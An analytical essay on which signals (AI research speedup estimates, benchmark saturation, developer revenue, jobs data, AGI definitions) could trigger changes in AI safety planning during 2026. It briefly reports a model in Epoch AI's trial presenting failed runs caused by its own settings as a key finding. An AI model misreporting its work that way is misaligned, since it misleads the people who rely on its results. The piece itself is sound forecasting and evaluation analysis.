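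In October 2026 Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index, tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently devised, and found that they couldn't. This doesn't necessarily conflict with research going ten times faster, because Epoch AI tested whether models could do a piece of research, while METR studied how much faster people and models were progressing together.

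METR also found that AI couldn't yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though staff described "signs of life." For now, AI mainly helps people do their own research, for instance by making experiments quicker to set up.

If people still have to spend a fifth of their old working time choosing experiments and interpreting the results without AI, they would be only five times faster even if AI did everything else instantly. To make them ten times faster, AI has to remove 90 percent of that working time, including much of the reading, discussion and thinking. Epoch AI's result therefore gives some reason to doubt the high end of Cotra's range, unless trying far more ideas also makes up for weaker judgment about which ones to try. It is much weaker evidence against a doubling of overall progress, since a labor speedup of three can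 be enough for that in the table.

The same result shows why a test of autonomous research would have been the wrong trigger for someone worried about the pace of AI research. It would not have gone off in October, when Anthropic was probably already moving much faster than a year before. The test would suit a foundation that wants to know when AI can take over an entire research project, and outsiders can run it without a company's permission.

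### Who changed their minds

Cotra called the November assessment the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years. She wrote that if the acceleration keeps reinforcing itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, and Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also brought its dates forward.

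Mowshowitz barely changed his view because he had already made his big changes. Six weeks before, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speedup at 1.5 or more, and a card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models had put it at about 1.7. People at the leading companies had also been warning that things were moving fast. He thinks anyone who made a major update in November had made a mistake earlier. That is a little harsh on people who distrusted a developer's estimates of its own progress, since METR's assessment was the first by an outside group with this much access. But the figures had already been published, and few people had decided what they would do if the speedup reached 1.5.

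*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separates two conclusions that people tend to conflate. Davidson updated strongly toward the first, that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected. He updated only moderately toward the second, that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence, even if the supply of computing power stays fixed.

For progress to keep accelerating, more capable models have to supply more research labor, the extra labor has to produce more effective research even without more computing power, and the research has to produce still better models. Davidson thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed and the third a bit stronger. He changed his mind least about the second, whether extra labor helps without more computing power. A doubling of the pace of progress counts against the extreme view that extra labor hardly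 helps, but it doesn't test the more moderate view that computing power will limit the speedup to several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several potential bottlenecks. Davidson concludes that progress may or may not keep accelerating.

### Acting before the number is settled

If Cotra's naive extrapolation is right, an organization that waits for a confirmed doubling has less than a year left, and it will have spent part of that year waiting for confirmation. If Davidson's moderate bottlenecks are real, it has more time, but still less than it would have had at the old pace. Either way, waiting for a doubling leaves too little time for a project that takes several years.

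Lowering the trigger to a speedup of 1.3 would in principle make it come earlier, but METR's estimates for the same company and year ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, so people could argue for months about whether a speedup of 1.3 was real. Anthropic's policy suggests it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, but doesn't name any.

An organization could instead act when a leading developer can no longer confidently rule out a doubling. This condition also depends on a judgment, but one that a reader of the public August report could have made. Anthropic still said "not yet," but it had lowered its confidence, and its models were nearing the limit of what its tests could measure. Someone who acted then would have done so 12 weeks before METR's November assessment.

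They would also have risked a false alarm, and the trigger may still look like one if the estimate of 1.4 for all developers turns out to be better. This version of the trigger is therefore best for steps that are easy to reverse, such as moving a few researchers onto monitoring AI agents or drafting legislation in advance.

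## What does it show when AI tops out a benchmark?

By August, Anthropic's models were approaching the maximum score on the company's own research tests. Nearly every benchmark eventually saturates, meaning that models score so close to the ceiling that their scores no longer separate them. Saturation is much easier to see than to interpret, and that visibility makes it a tempting trigger for changing safety strategy.

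### Why scores flatten

Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-curve. Early models fail almost everything, later ones improve quickly on the many tasks of medium difficulty, and eventually only the hardest or broken tasks are left. If each step of progress doubles a model's odds of solving a typical task, a score that starts at 50 percent rises to 67, 80, 89, 94 and then 97. The first step adds 17 points and the fifth adds three, even though the model improved by the same amount each time.

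If a benchmark's answer key is wrong for some tasks, even a perfect model can't score 100 percent. People who don't know the highest achievable score may then mistake flattening scores for a slowdown in AI progress.

A very high score can mean that models have mastered the skill, that the test covers only a narrow and tidy part of it, or that the answers leaked into the training data. New tasks of the same kind help to detect a leak, because a model that memorized the old answers will do worse on them. But these tasks are as narrow as the original test, so someone has to try the model on real work to see whether it has the broader skill.

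### The 500 bugs of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source projects. For each task, the model gets a description of a problem and the code from before the fix. It passes if its change makes certain failing tests succeed without breaking anything else, and it isn't shown the tests. OpenAI published this version in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older set and removed the bad ones. Developers soon quoted scores on it whenever they released a model.

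OpenAI stopped using the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were the cause. Engineers audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. In one, the tests looked for a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned, so a correct fix would fail if it used another name. In another, the tests covered three separate problems, only one of which was in the description.

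That makes about 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4 percent of the benchmark, which would put the real ceiling near 83.6 percent. If the ceiling were 100 percent, a rise in score from 74.9 to 80.9 percent would multiply a model's odds of success by about 1.4. With a ceiling of 83.6 percent, the same rise multiplies its odds on the sound tasks by about 3.5. The apparent slowdown could therefore have been rapid progress, and METR's measurements suggest that it was. Over roughly the same period, the time horizon of the best models rose from a little over two hours to about 12 hours.

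This calculation assumes that models never pass the flawed tasks, but they sometimes did. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a new parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Google's model did so for one task given only the task's ID.

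So the scores reflected both skill and memory, and nobody could say how much of each. OpenAI stopped reporting them and recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder leaks. OpenAI was judging a test of its own products, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page also labels the benchmark "Flawed." If someone had chosen a score of 90 percent as a trigger, models could have reached it mainly by remembering answers.

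### ARC-AGI-3 and its two scores

The ARC Prize Foundation designs puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI. Its third benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, came out in late March 2026 and consists of simple turn-based games with no instructions. The player must explore, work out the rules, guess what counts as winning, and then plan how to win.

ARC Prize first tested the games on about 500 members of the public, who weren't selected for puzzle skill, and people were able to solve every game. The score also depends on efficiency, measured by comparing the number of moves a model makes on each level with the median for people who finished it. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 percent on the publicly available games, so 100 percent is well above an ordinary player's score.

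At first the leading models could barely play. In the spring, The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1 percent. By November, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent on ARC Prize's standard setup and 100 percent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
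|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The two setups differ in what the model can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the problem as the company saw it in July. The official software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once that record grew too long, the software also cut off the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

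ARC Prize has since adopted both setups. It explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the standard setup compares models under identical, minimal conditions, while the adapted one measures what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. Someone worried about what AI can do in the world should probably prefer the adapted score, since OpenAI uses the same settings in its products. A company comparing suppliers might prefer the standard one. A trigger of "90 percent on ARC-AGI-3" would have fired in early September on one setup but still hadn't fired by early December on the other.

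GPT-6 Astra's results also show that saturation makes a benchmark worse at measuring differences in performance. Users can choose how much the model reasons before it acts. Across the six levels of reasoning effort, its scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent on the standard setup but only from 96.7 to 99.9 percent on the adapted setup, where the highest level did slightly worse than the third-highest. Because the best adapted score was already 99.9 percent, GPT-6.2 Astra could improve on it by only a tenth of a point, however much better the new model was.

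Leaked test games seem unlikely to explain much of this. ARC Prize took the headline scores from games it doesn't publish, although it has to run those games through the companies' own systems. The models also needed less exploration than ARC Prize had predicted. It had expected even an AI that solved the games to need far more exploration than a person, but in the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average.

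So the result shows real skill on a narrow test. ARC Prize notes that the games, unlike most of the world, have fixed rules and definite goals. It warned at launch that saturating the benchmark wouldn't prove that AGI had arrived. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the result impressive but expected "loads of problems" on open-ended real tasks.

### Could AI do Epoch AI's work?

Epoch AI tested that expectation on its own staff's jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores.

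The trial's first round, in October, used 11 tasks such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. People graded the results against the same rubric they would use for a colleague, where 100 percent means that Epoch AI could hand the task over. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn that this doesn't mean AI is 65 percent of the way to automation, because models may be collecting the easy points. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs gave no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A manager would have to redo the analysis, if they noticed the mistake at all.

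Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmark scores overstate how much useful work a model can do. Designers often build benchmarks to separate new models from old ones, without comparing either to people. They favor tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models for the test. Users have noticed a similar gap. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) says GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

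The trial is a useful correction, but its headline result would also make a poor trigger. Epoch AI had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. If Epoch AI keeps removing the tasks AI can do, "no model met the standard on any task" will stay true however good AI becomes. Snewman found the same flaw in counting open software tickets.

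A model could also go from meeting 65 percent of the rubric on every task to meeting 95 percent without changing the headline verdict. The average score is therefore more useful to track, along with the list of tasks that Epoch AI has stopped testing because it now gives them to AI, though eleven tasks at one research group are a small sample of the world's work.

### When a safety test stops ruling anything out

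Saturation is a bigger problem for safety tests, because most of them are the easier kind, where failing rules out a danger but passing doesn't confirm it. A model that passes might have only just reached the level of the test or might already be dangerous, and the test can't show which. The first pass is still informative, and a planner could have made it the trigger, but later passes add almost no information.

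Most of Anthropic's tests of how well models work on their own had saturated by its February risk report, according to METR, so the company relied on other evidence, including the staff survey that METR criticized. In April, Claude Mythos Preview reached the ceiling of many more concrete tests. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of that model's system card, Anthropic therefore made judgment calls in concluding that catastrophic risks remained low.

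By August, Anthropic had an unreleased system called Model 2. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that staff used it heavily and that the company considered it a noticeable improvement on Claude Mythos 5 for many internal tasks. But Anthropic conceded in its August risk report that its "most concrete task-based evaluations" no longer captured such gains. In the same passage, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company says it is less confident than in earlier reports. Three months later, it declared its research threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress.

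Cybersecurity has the same problem. Axios also reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of GPT-6 Astra because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 100 percent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. A model that could barely complete the hardest task would get the same score as one that could do far more. Testers may be less confident after such a result because the benchmark can't measure ability beyond its hardest task, not because the danger has increased. They need a harder test to make a more precise assessment.

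### What a saturated benchmark is still good for

Saturation has advantages as a signal. The leaderboards are public, and running GPT-6 Astra at its best settings on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $19,000 to $26,000, far less than METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic. The result is also hard to deny. Marcus, a longstanding critic of AI companies' claims, accepted the score the day ARC Prize published it and disputed only what it meant.

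How quickly AI masters new tests may be more informative than any one score. ARC-AGI-3 lasted a little over five months before a model saturated it on the adapted setup. The winning score in ARC Prize's annual competition on the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, rose from 24 percent in 2025 to 91 percent in 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that within six months, the best models went from struggling to beat Slay the Spire, a difficult commercial strategy game that wasn't designed as a test for AI, to winning over 90 percent of runs at its basic difficulty.

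But a benchmark's lifespan depends on how hard it is at release as well as on how fast AI improves. A harder test lasts longer, and scores on it may stay near zero for a year while models get much better. Comparing lifespans is only fair between tests that were about equally far beyond AI's abilities when they appeared, and nobody has a good way to measure that.

Topping out a benchmark is more informative when a model does it on several unrelated tests at once. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it reported 98 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, as well as the near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 and the perfect score on ExploitBench. A single leak or badly designed test is unlikely to explain all three results. Still, OpenAI chose which results to announce, and all three tests have answers that a program can check. The results are good evidence of a broad advance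 on problems with checkable answers, but weak evidence about judgment, which is where models failed at Epoch AI.

Planners can use saturation as a trigger for a low-effort step, such as trying the new model on a few real jobs, if they name the setup and require unpublished tasks. Testers should act before saturation, because scores rise quickly in the middle of the S-curve. On ARC-AGI-3's standard setup, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8 percent in July to 62.7 percent at the start of September. A team that waits for 95 percent before starting on a replacement will have nothing to measure with for months. ARC Prize is now in that position on its adapted setup. According to Faisal, it plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas, which is closer to what automated research would need than solving puzzle games.

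## Do revenue, adoption and jobs data arrive in time?

A large part of revenue's appeal as a trigger is that it shows whether people will pay to use a model, which even a near-perfect benchmark score doesn't show. A company that keeps paying for AI has usually found a use for it, and a developer's sales reflect many such decisions across coding, legal work, customer service and other fields. It is also harder to train a model to do well on every customer's work than on one test. Sales are hard to fake for long, because auditors check a listed company's annual accounts and investors can sue over false figures. Government approval doesn't guarantee those figures, however. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the paperwork for its November share sale, notes that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has not vouched for its accuracy.

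Revenue has also surprised people whose benchmark forecasts were good. Epoch AI helped analyze a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress for 2025. Half of them expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030, so the group wasn't skeptical. Their median forecast for the best FrontierMath score was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7. But they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in annualized revenue, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure in the survey explains part of the miss, but probably not most of it.

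### Anthropic's growth slowed as its research sped up

Anthropic's prospectus gave outsiders their first detailed look at a leading developer's accounts. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports the latest figures. Those for the fourth quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 can be calculated by subtraction from half-year totals and from the full-year figure in *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (PYMNTS, 2026).

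| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Growth over the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $1.4 billion | – |
| October–December 2025 | about $2.0 billion | about 40% |
| January–March 2026 | about $4.7 billion | about 135% |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% |
| July–September 2026 | $17 billion | 47% |

Revenue grew twelvefold in a year, which is strong evidence that the models had become much more useful. But the last row shows a problem with using revenue as a trigger. METR estimated that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, yet the company's sales growth had just fallen by two-thirds. A planner who took the slower growth to mean there was more time would have been wrong.

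OpenAI's figures are harder to interpret. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20 percent below what it had expected. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra had just scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3's adapted setup. Some early users disliked the model, and competitors were selling good ones. One developer's revenue partly measures how it is doing against its rivals, so a trigger should use the total for several developers.

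Annualized revenue, or the run rate, is also an informal number. A company usually calculates it by scaling up revenue from a short period to a full year. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, says OpenAI combines its subscription revenue with a projection of how much customers will use its products. Run rates can still roughly match actual revenue. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) gives Anthropic's run rate as $47 billion in late May, and four times its actual second-quarter revenue is $46.4 billion.

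### From a new ability to a published figure

A new ability has to pass through several steps before it appears in a developer's accounts.

A developer has to release a model before revenue, adoption and jobs data can reflect it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after its predecessor, so it can't have held the better model back for long. But by August its staff were heavily using Model 2, which was not for sale.

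Customers then have to work the model into what they do, which programmers have done quickly. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) quotes a September 2025 announcement that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a revenue run rate above $500 million and that its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months. By April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) put the run rate at over $2.5 billion.

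The customer's output may take longer to grow. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarizes an October study, reported by Ars Technica, in which coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people still had to review all the code. A firm like that pays for AI well before it has anything more to sell, so productivity statistics should lag behind AI developers' revenue.

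Contracts can further delay the effect of better models on revenue. A customer with a fixed annual subscription pays the same until renewal, however useful the model becomes. Billing by use adds almost no delay, and Anthropic attributes its recent growth to higher usage.

Finally, the delay depends on how soon someone publishes the figures. Run rates can leak within days. Anthropic's third-quarter results came out 33 days after the quarter ended, while its first-half results took 118 days because they appeared only with the public prospectus on October 26.

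A new capability would take roughly five to nine months to show up in revenue data: a month or two before release, three months for customers to adopt the model, and one to four months for the accounts. That estimate is an optimistic guess based on software, where customers have moved fastest. In the rule for counting back from a danger, this delay is m, the time needed for detection. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, an organization that needs a year to respond would have to set its trigger between 1/26 and 1/57 of the danger level. If detection took three months, it could set the trigger at 1/18. Revenue that early would probably look too small to justify a major change of plans.

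### Thirteen times cheaper

Revenue is the price of each task multiplied by the number of tasks, and the price has been falling fast. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

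Suppose a developer sells 100 million tasks at $1 each, for $100 million in revenue. A year later, work of the same quality costs 1/13 as much, or 7.7 cents per task.

| Tasks sold in the second year | Growth in work done | Revenue | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 5-fold | $38 million | −62% |
| 1.3 billion | 13-fold | $100 million | none |
| 2.6 billion | 26-fold | $200 million | +100% |

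In the first row, AI does five times as much work while revenue falls by more than half. A trigger set at a doubling of revenue wouldn't fire until AI was doing 26 times as much work.

Adjusting revenue for falling prices is difficult because there is no agreed price index. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year when that level is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites work that put the annual fall at 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems and 3.23-fold on another. After one year, a planner using the 24.5-fold rate would estimate that AI was doing nearly eight times as much work for the same revenue as a planner using the 3.23-fold rate would.

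For the leading developers, the problem is smaller than the 13-fold figure suggests. Roodman and Bye's rate is a fall of about 47 percent a quarter. Applied to all of Anthropic's second-quarter sales, that would have cost the company about $5.5 billion by the third quarter. Anthropic says that price cuts and discounts cost it about $600 million, and that without them its revenue would have grown by about 52 percent instead of 47 percent. This is probably because most of its customers move to a better model and pay for the improvement, rather than keep buying last year's performance at this year's prices.

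Most of the AI use that doesn't show up in revenue involves older abilities, and some of it is free. Epoch AI found that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. Someone who runs such a model at home to plan an attack may never pay an AI developer anything.

Counting users avoids the price problem but few others. In the October 8 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) reported that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled. That is a large change in people's habits, but this kind of survey counts someone who asks for recipes every day the same as someone who runs a team of agents. The measure also has a ceiling, because people who already use AI daily can't add to the count.

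### How the revenue forecasts turned out

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. It included revenue forecasts so that people could check whether the world was following the same path. It forecast that the leading company would have $18 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2025, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. The forecast for 2026 was $55 billion, which Anthropic passed with third-quarter revenue equivalent to $68 billion a year.

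The forecasts of company value were less accurate. In the scenario, a company was worth $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI reached that value in October. The scenario's figure for 2026 was $2.5 trillion. Anthropic went public at about $1.5 trillion, according to Landymore, and by December 4 its shares had risen 45 percent, putting its value at roughly $2.2 trillion.

*Comments on “AI 2027”* called one of the later forecasts, $140 billion in revenue for OpenAI in 2027, implausible, partly because OpenAI itself did not expect to pass $125 billion until 2029. OpenAI would now have to nearly triple its run rate to reach $140 billion. Anthropic would only have to double its own, so Anthropic, rather than OpenAI, may turn out to be the company that reaches the forecast revenue.

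When the AI Futures Project graded its predictions in early 2026, revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, but its quantitative measures as a whole were moving at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research was also behind schedule. METR's November report later implied a speedup five months ahead of the scenario. That agrees with the earlier revenue figure, but this is a single case, and the earlier estimates of research speedup were poor, so the agreement could easily be luck.

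In August the group had gone further and made revenue one of three ways to forecast when AI would automate coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, fitted a curve relating a leading developer's revenue to its models' capabilities, then guessed how much revenue a company would have when it reached automation. The resulting forecast was close to those from the other two methods, which used task length and the speedup of programmers. These forecasts did not prepare the group for November, when METR's estimates implied a research speedup that their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, name METR's report as the main reason for their new dates. That report relied on evidence from inside a developer rather than sales data.

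### Freelance projects and actual jobs

The Remote Labor Index avoids most of the delay by measuring whether AI *could* do paid work, without waiting for anyone to hire it. AI agents are given real projects that freelancers were paid to do, and an agent's score is the share of its results that people judge at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

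A developer can run this test before it releases a model, so there is no wait for adoption, contracts or accounting. The set of projects also stays fixed, which avoids a problem snewman found with tracking live freelance marketplaces: clients would stop posting the jobs that AI could do. However, a fixed set can leak into training data, and it will saturate like any other benchmark.

A score of 41.3 percent doesn't mean AI has taken 41.3 percent of freelance work, because a client who can't tell which results are good still has to check all of them. Freelance projects also come with briefs written for strangers, which much office work lacks. In the same month, Epoch AI found that Fable 5.2 didn't meet its standard for employees on any of the tasks it tried. These results are compatible because Epoch AI had already given AI some of the work it could do, and its staff know things about their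 projects that no brief contains.

Evidence on employment comes even later. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of Danish workers to official records. It found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in any of 11 occupations, and could rule out effects larger than 1 percent. Both could be right, since a firm can stop hiring beginners long before it cuts anyone's pay. But the Danish surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when no agent could finish a day's work. Hiring of young people also depends on interest rates and on how many people firms hired in the last boom. Anyone who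 waited for economists to agree on how AI affects jobs would get evidence about models several generations old.

### Sales driven by fashion

Revenue can also give a false alarm. A startup may pay for AI with its investors' money and stop when that runs out, and a large company may buy AI because its competitors have. Developers may also be charging too little. One commenter on Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, so some of the fall in price is a subsidy. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year, according to Forlini.

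Anthropic also earns some of its revenue through companies it pays for computing power. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, calculates that it owes at least $269 billion for computing power to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which resell its models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through those companies' marketplaces and that five customers account for about a quarter of the total. Revenue could therefore change noticeably if a few large firms changed their minds.

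Reported revenue also depends on accounting method. If a customer pays a marketplace $100 for Claude and the marketplace keeps $20, a developer that reports gross revenue counts $100, while one that reports net revenue counts $80. Futurum Group says Anthropic's gross figures look inflated compared with those of companies that report net. If marketplaces kept 20 percent of half of a developer's sales, the difference would be 10 percent of gross revenue. That is small compared with twelvefold growth, but large enough to set off a trigger at a round number.

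Share prices are a worse trigger because they can move on news that has little to do with what AI can do. On December 4, Nvidia fell 8 percent and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, fell 12 percent. Investors had just read about OpenAI's flat revenue, and had watched Nvidia's chief executive testify to the Senate the day before.

### Dangerous before it earns anything

The biggest objection to economic triggers is that the most dangerous systems may not be for sale when it matters. A developer with a model that can do AI research can use it to help build the next model, and that work earns no revenue. Selling access might even be a worse use of scarce computing power. In the third quarter, Anthropic was already so short of computing power that it paid much higher prices for short-term supply. A developer in that position could see its sales growth slow *because* its models had become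 so valuable internally. There is no public evidence that this happened at Anthropic, but revenue figures couldn't rule it out.

Costs may be more informative than sales, since a company has to pay for the computers its models run on whether or not customers are using them. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, and that this spending is growing fourfold a year. Stewart also mentions that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding is soaring. But total spending doesn't show how much went to serving customers, training models or running agents on research. A rule requiring developers to publish that breakdown each quarter would give outsiders a far better trigger than revenue, if governments could get companies to agree to it.

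Until then, economic data are most useful for checking an earlier signal. Suppose a research group moves two people onto new work when METR's time horizon reaches the trigger level. Before moving the other ten, it could wait two quarters to see whether the leading developers' combined revenue has kept growing. If sales have surged, the models are probably useful well beyond METR's tasks. If sales have stalled, the group should check for price cuts, a shortage of computers or a badly received model before deciding that the first signal was wrong. It shouldn't call off preparations for automated AI research because of weak sales, since that research can happen without customers.

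A ministry preparing for job losses has an easier problem, because that harm is itself economic and takes time to spread. It could draft its measures when AI scores above, say, 25% on the Remote Labor Index, which happened in November, and wait to spend heavily until payroll records show people losing work.

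## Can the arrival of AGI serve as a trigger?

People who plan to change course "when AGI arrives" have no definite evidence to check, unlike a ministry that waits for payroll records. The plan still appeals to people because leading developers have made AGI their stated goal, and a single event would stand in for every danger.

OpenAI's 2018 charter commits the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

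Whether Google DeepMind meets that condition depends on which co-founder's forecast is used. In late November 2026, Shane Legg put the chance of what he calls Minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50 percent, according to Digg, which would meet the condition with almost a year to spare. Demis Hassabis expects AGI in two to three years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'*, which would narrowly miss it. The two men mean different things by AGI. OpenAI no longer has to choose between their forecasts, because its April 2026 principles omit the promise to step aside, as index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* reports. Anyone else who wants to use AGI as a trigger needs a definition that states what somebody would observe.

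### The main definitions and their tests

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." It doesn't specify whether "most" refers to tasks, jobs or wages, or which year's work counts. If AI took over half of today's paid work and people moved into new occupations, someone could argue that people were still better than AI at most of the work they were paid to do.

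In *Position* (2023), a Google DeepMind paper usually known as "Levels of AGI," Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Legg and colleagues grade how well a system performs separately from how wide a range of tasks it covers. Their levels for general systems run from Emerging, about as good as an unskilled person, through Competent, Expert and Virtuoso to Superhuman. According to *Researchers propose a taxonomy for artificial general intelligence*, the team rated the large models of 2023 as Emerging.

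*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures AGI with a score based on ten abilities, such as reading and writing, mathematics and long-term memory, each weighted 10 percent. The forecasting site Metaculus instead lists concrete feats in two questions, one for "weakly general" AI and one for a stronger form.

| Definition | What somebody would have to observe | Where it stands |
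|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Autonomous systems beat people at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's president believes AI is there; the company hasn't declared it |
| Morris and colleagues, Competent level | AI at least matches the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | No agreed set of tests |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 100 percent across ten abilities, judged against a well-educated adult | GPT-5 scored about 57 percent in 2025 |
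| Legg's Minimal AGI | AI can do the cognitive tasks that most people can do | Legg said in September that it was too early to declare AGI |
| Hassabis's Einstein Test | A system trained only on what was known in 1911 derives general relativity | A proposal |
| Metaculus, weaker question | A Turing test, sentences with ambiguous pronouns, SAT mathematics and the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge | Apparently open in late November |
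| Metaculus, stronger question | A harder Turing test, exam questions, programming and building a model car | Median forecast of September 2032, as of March 2026 |

Video Highlight's *The arrival of AGI*, a summary of an interview with Legg, explains that he wanted a standard neither too high nor too low. Hassabis's standard is far higher, since very few people could have developed general relativity, which Einstein finished in 1915. His test would also be hard to run. One modern textbook in the training data would spoil it, and far less text survives from before 1911 than developers now train on, so a model might fail only because it had too little training data.

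The score from Hendrycks and colleagues is easier to track, but very different models can get the same score. A model with full marks on nine of the ten abilities and zero on storing long-term memories, where GPT-5 also got zero, would score 90 percent, and so would a model that got 90 percent on every ability. The first model couldn't remember last week's work, but it might still be excellent at breaking into computers.

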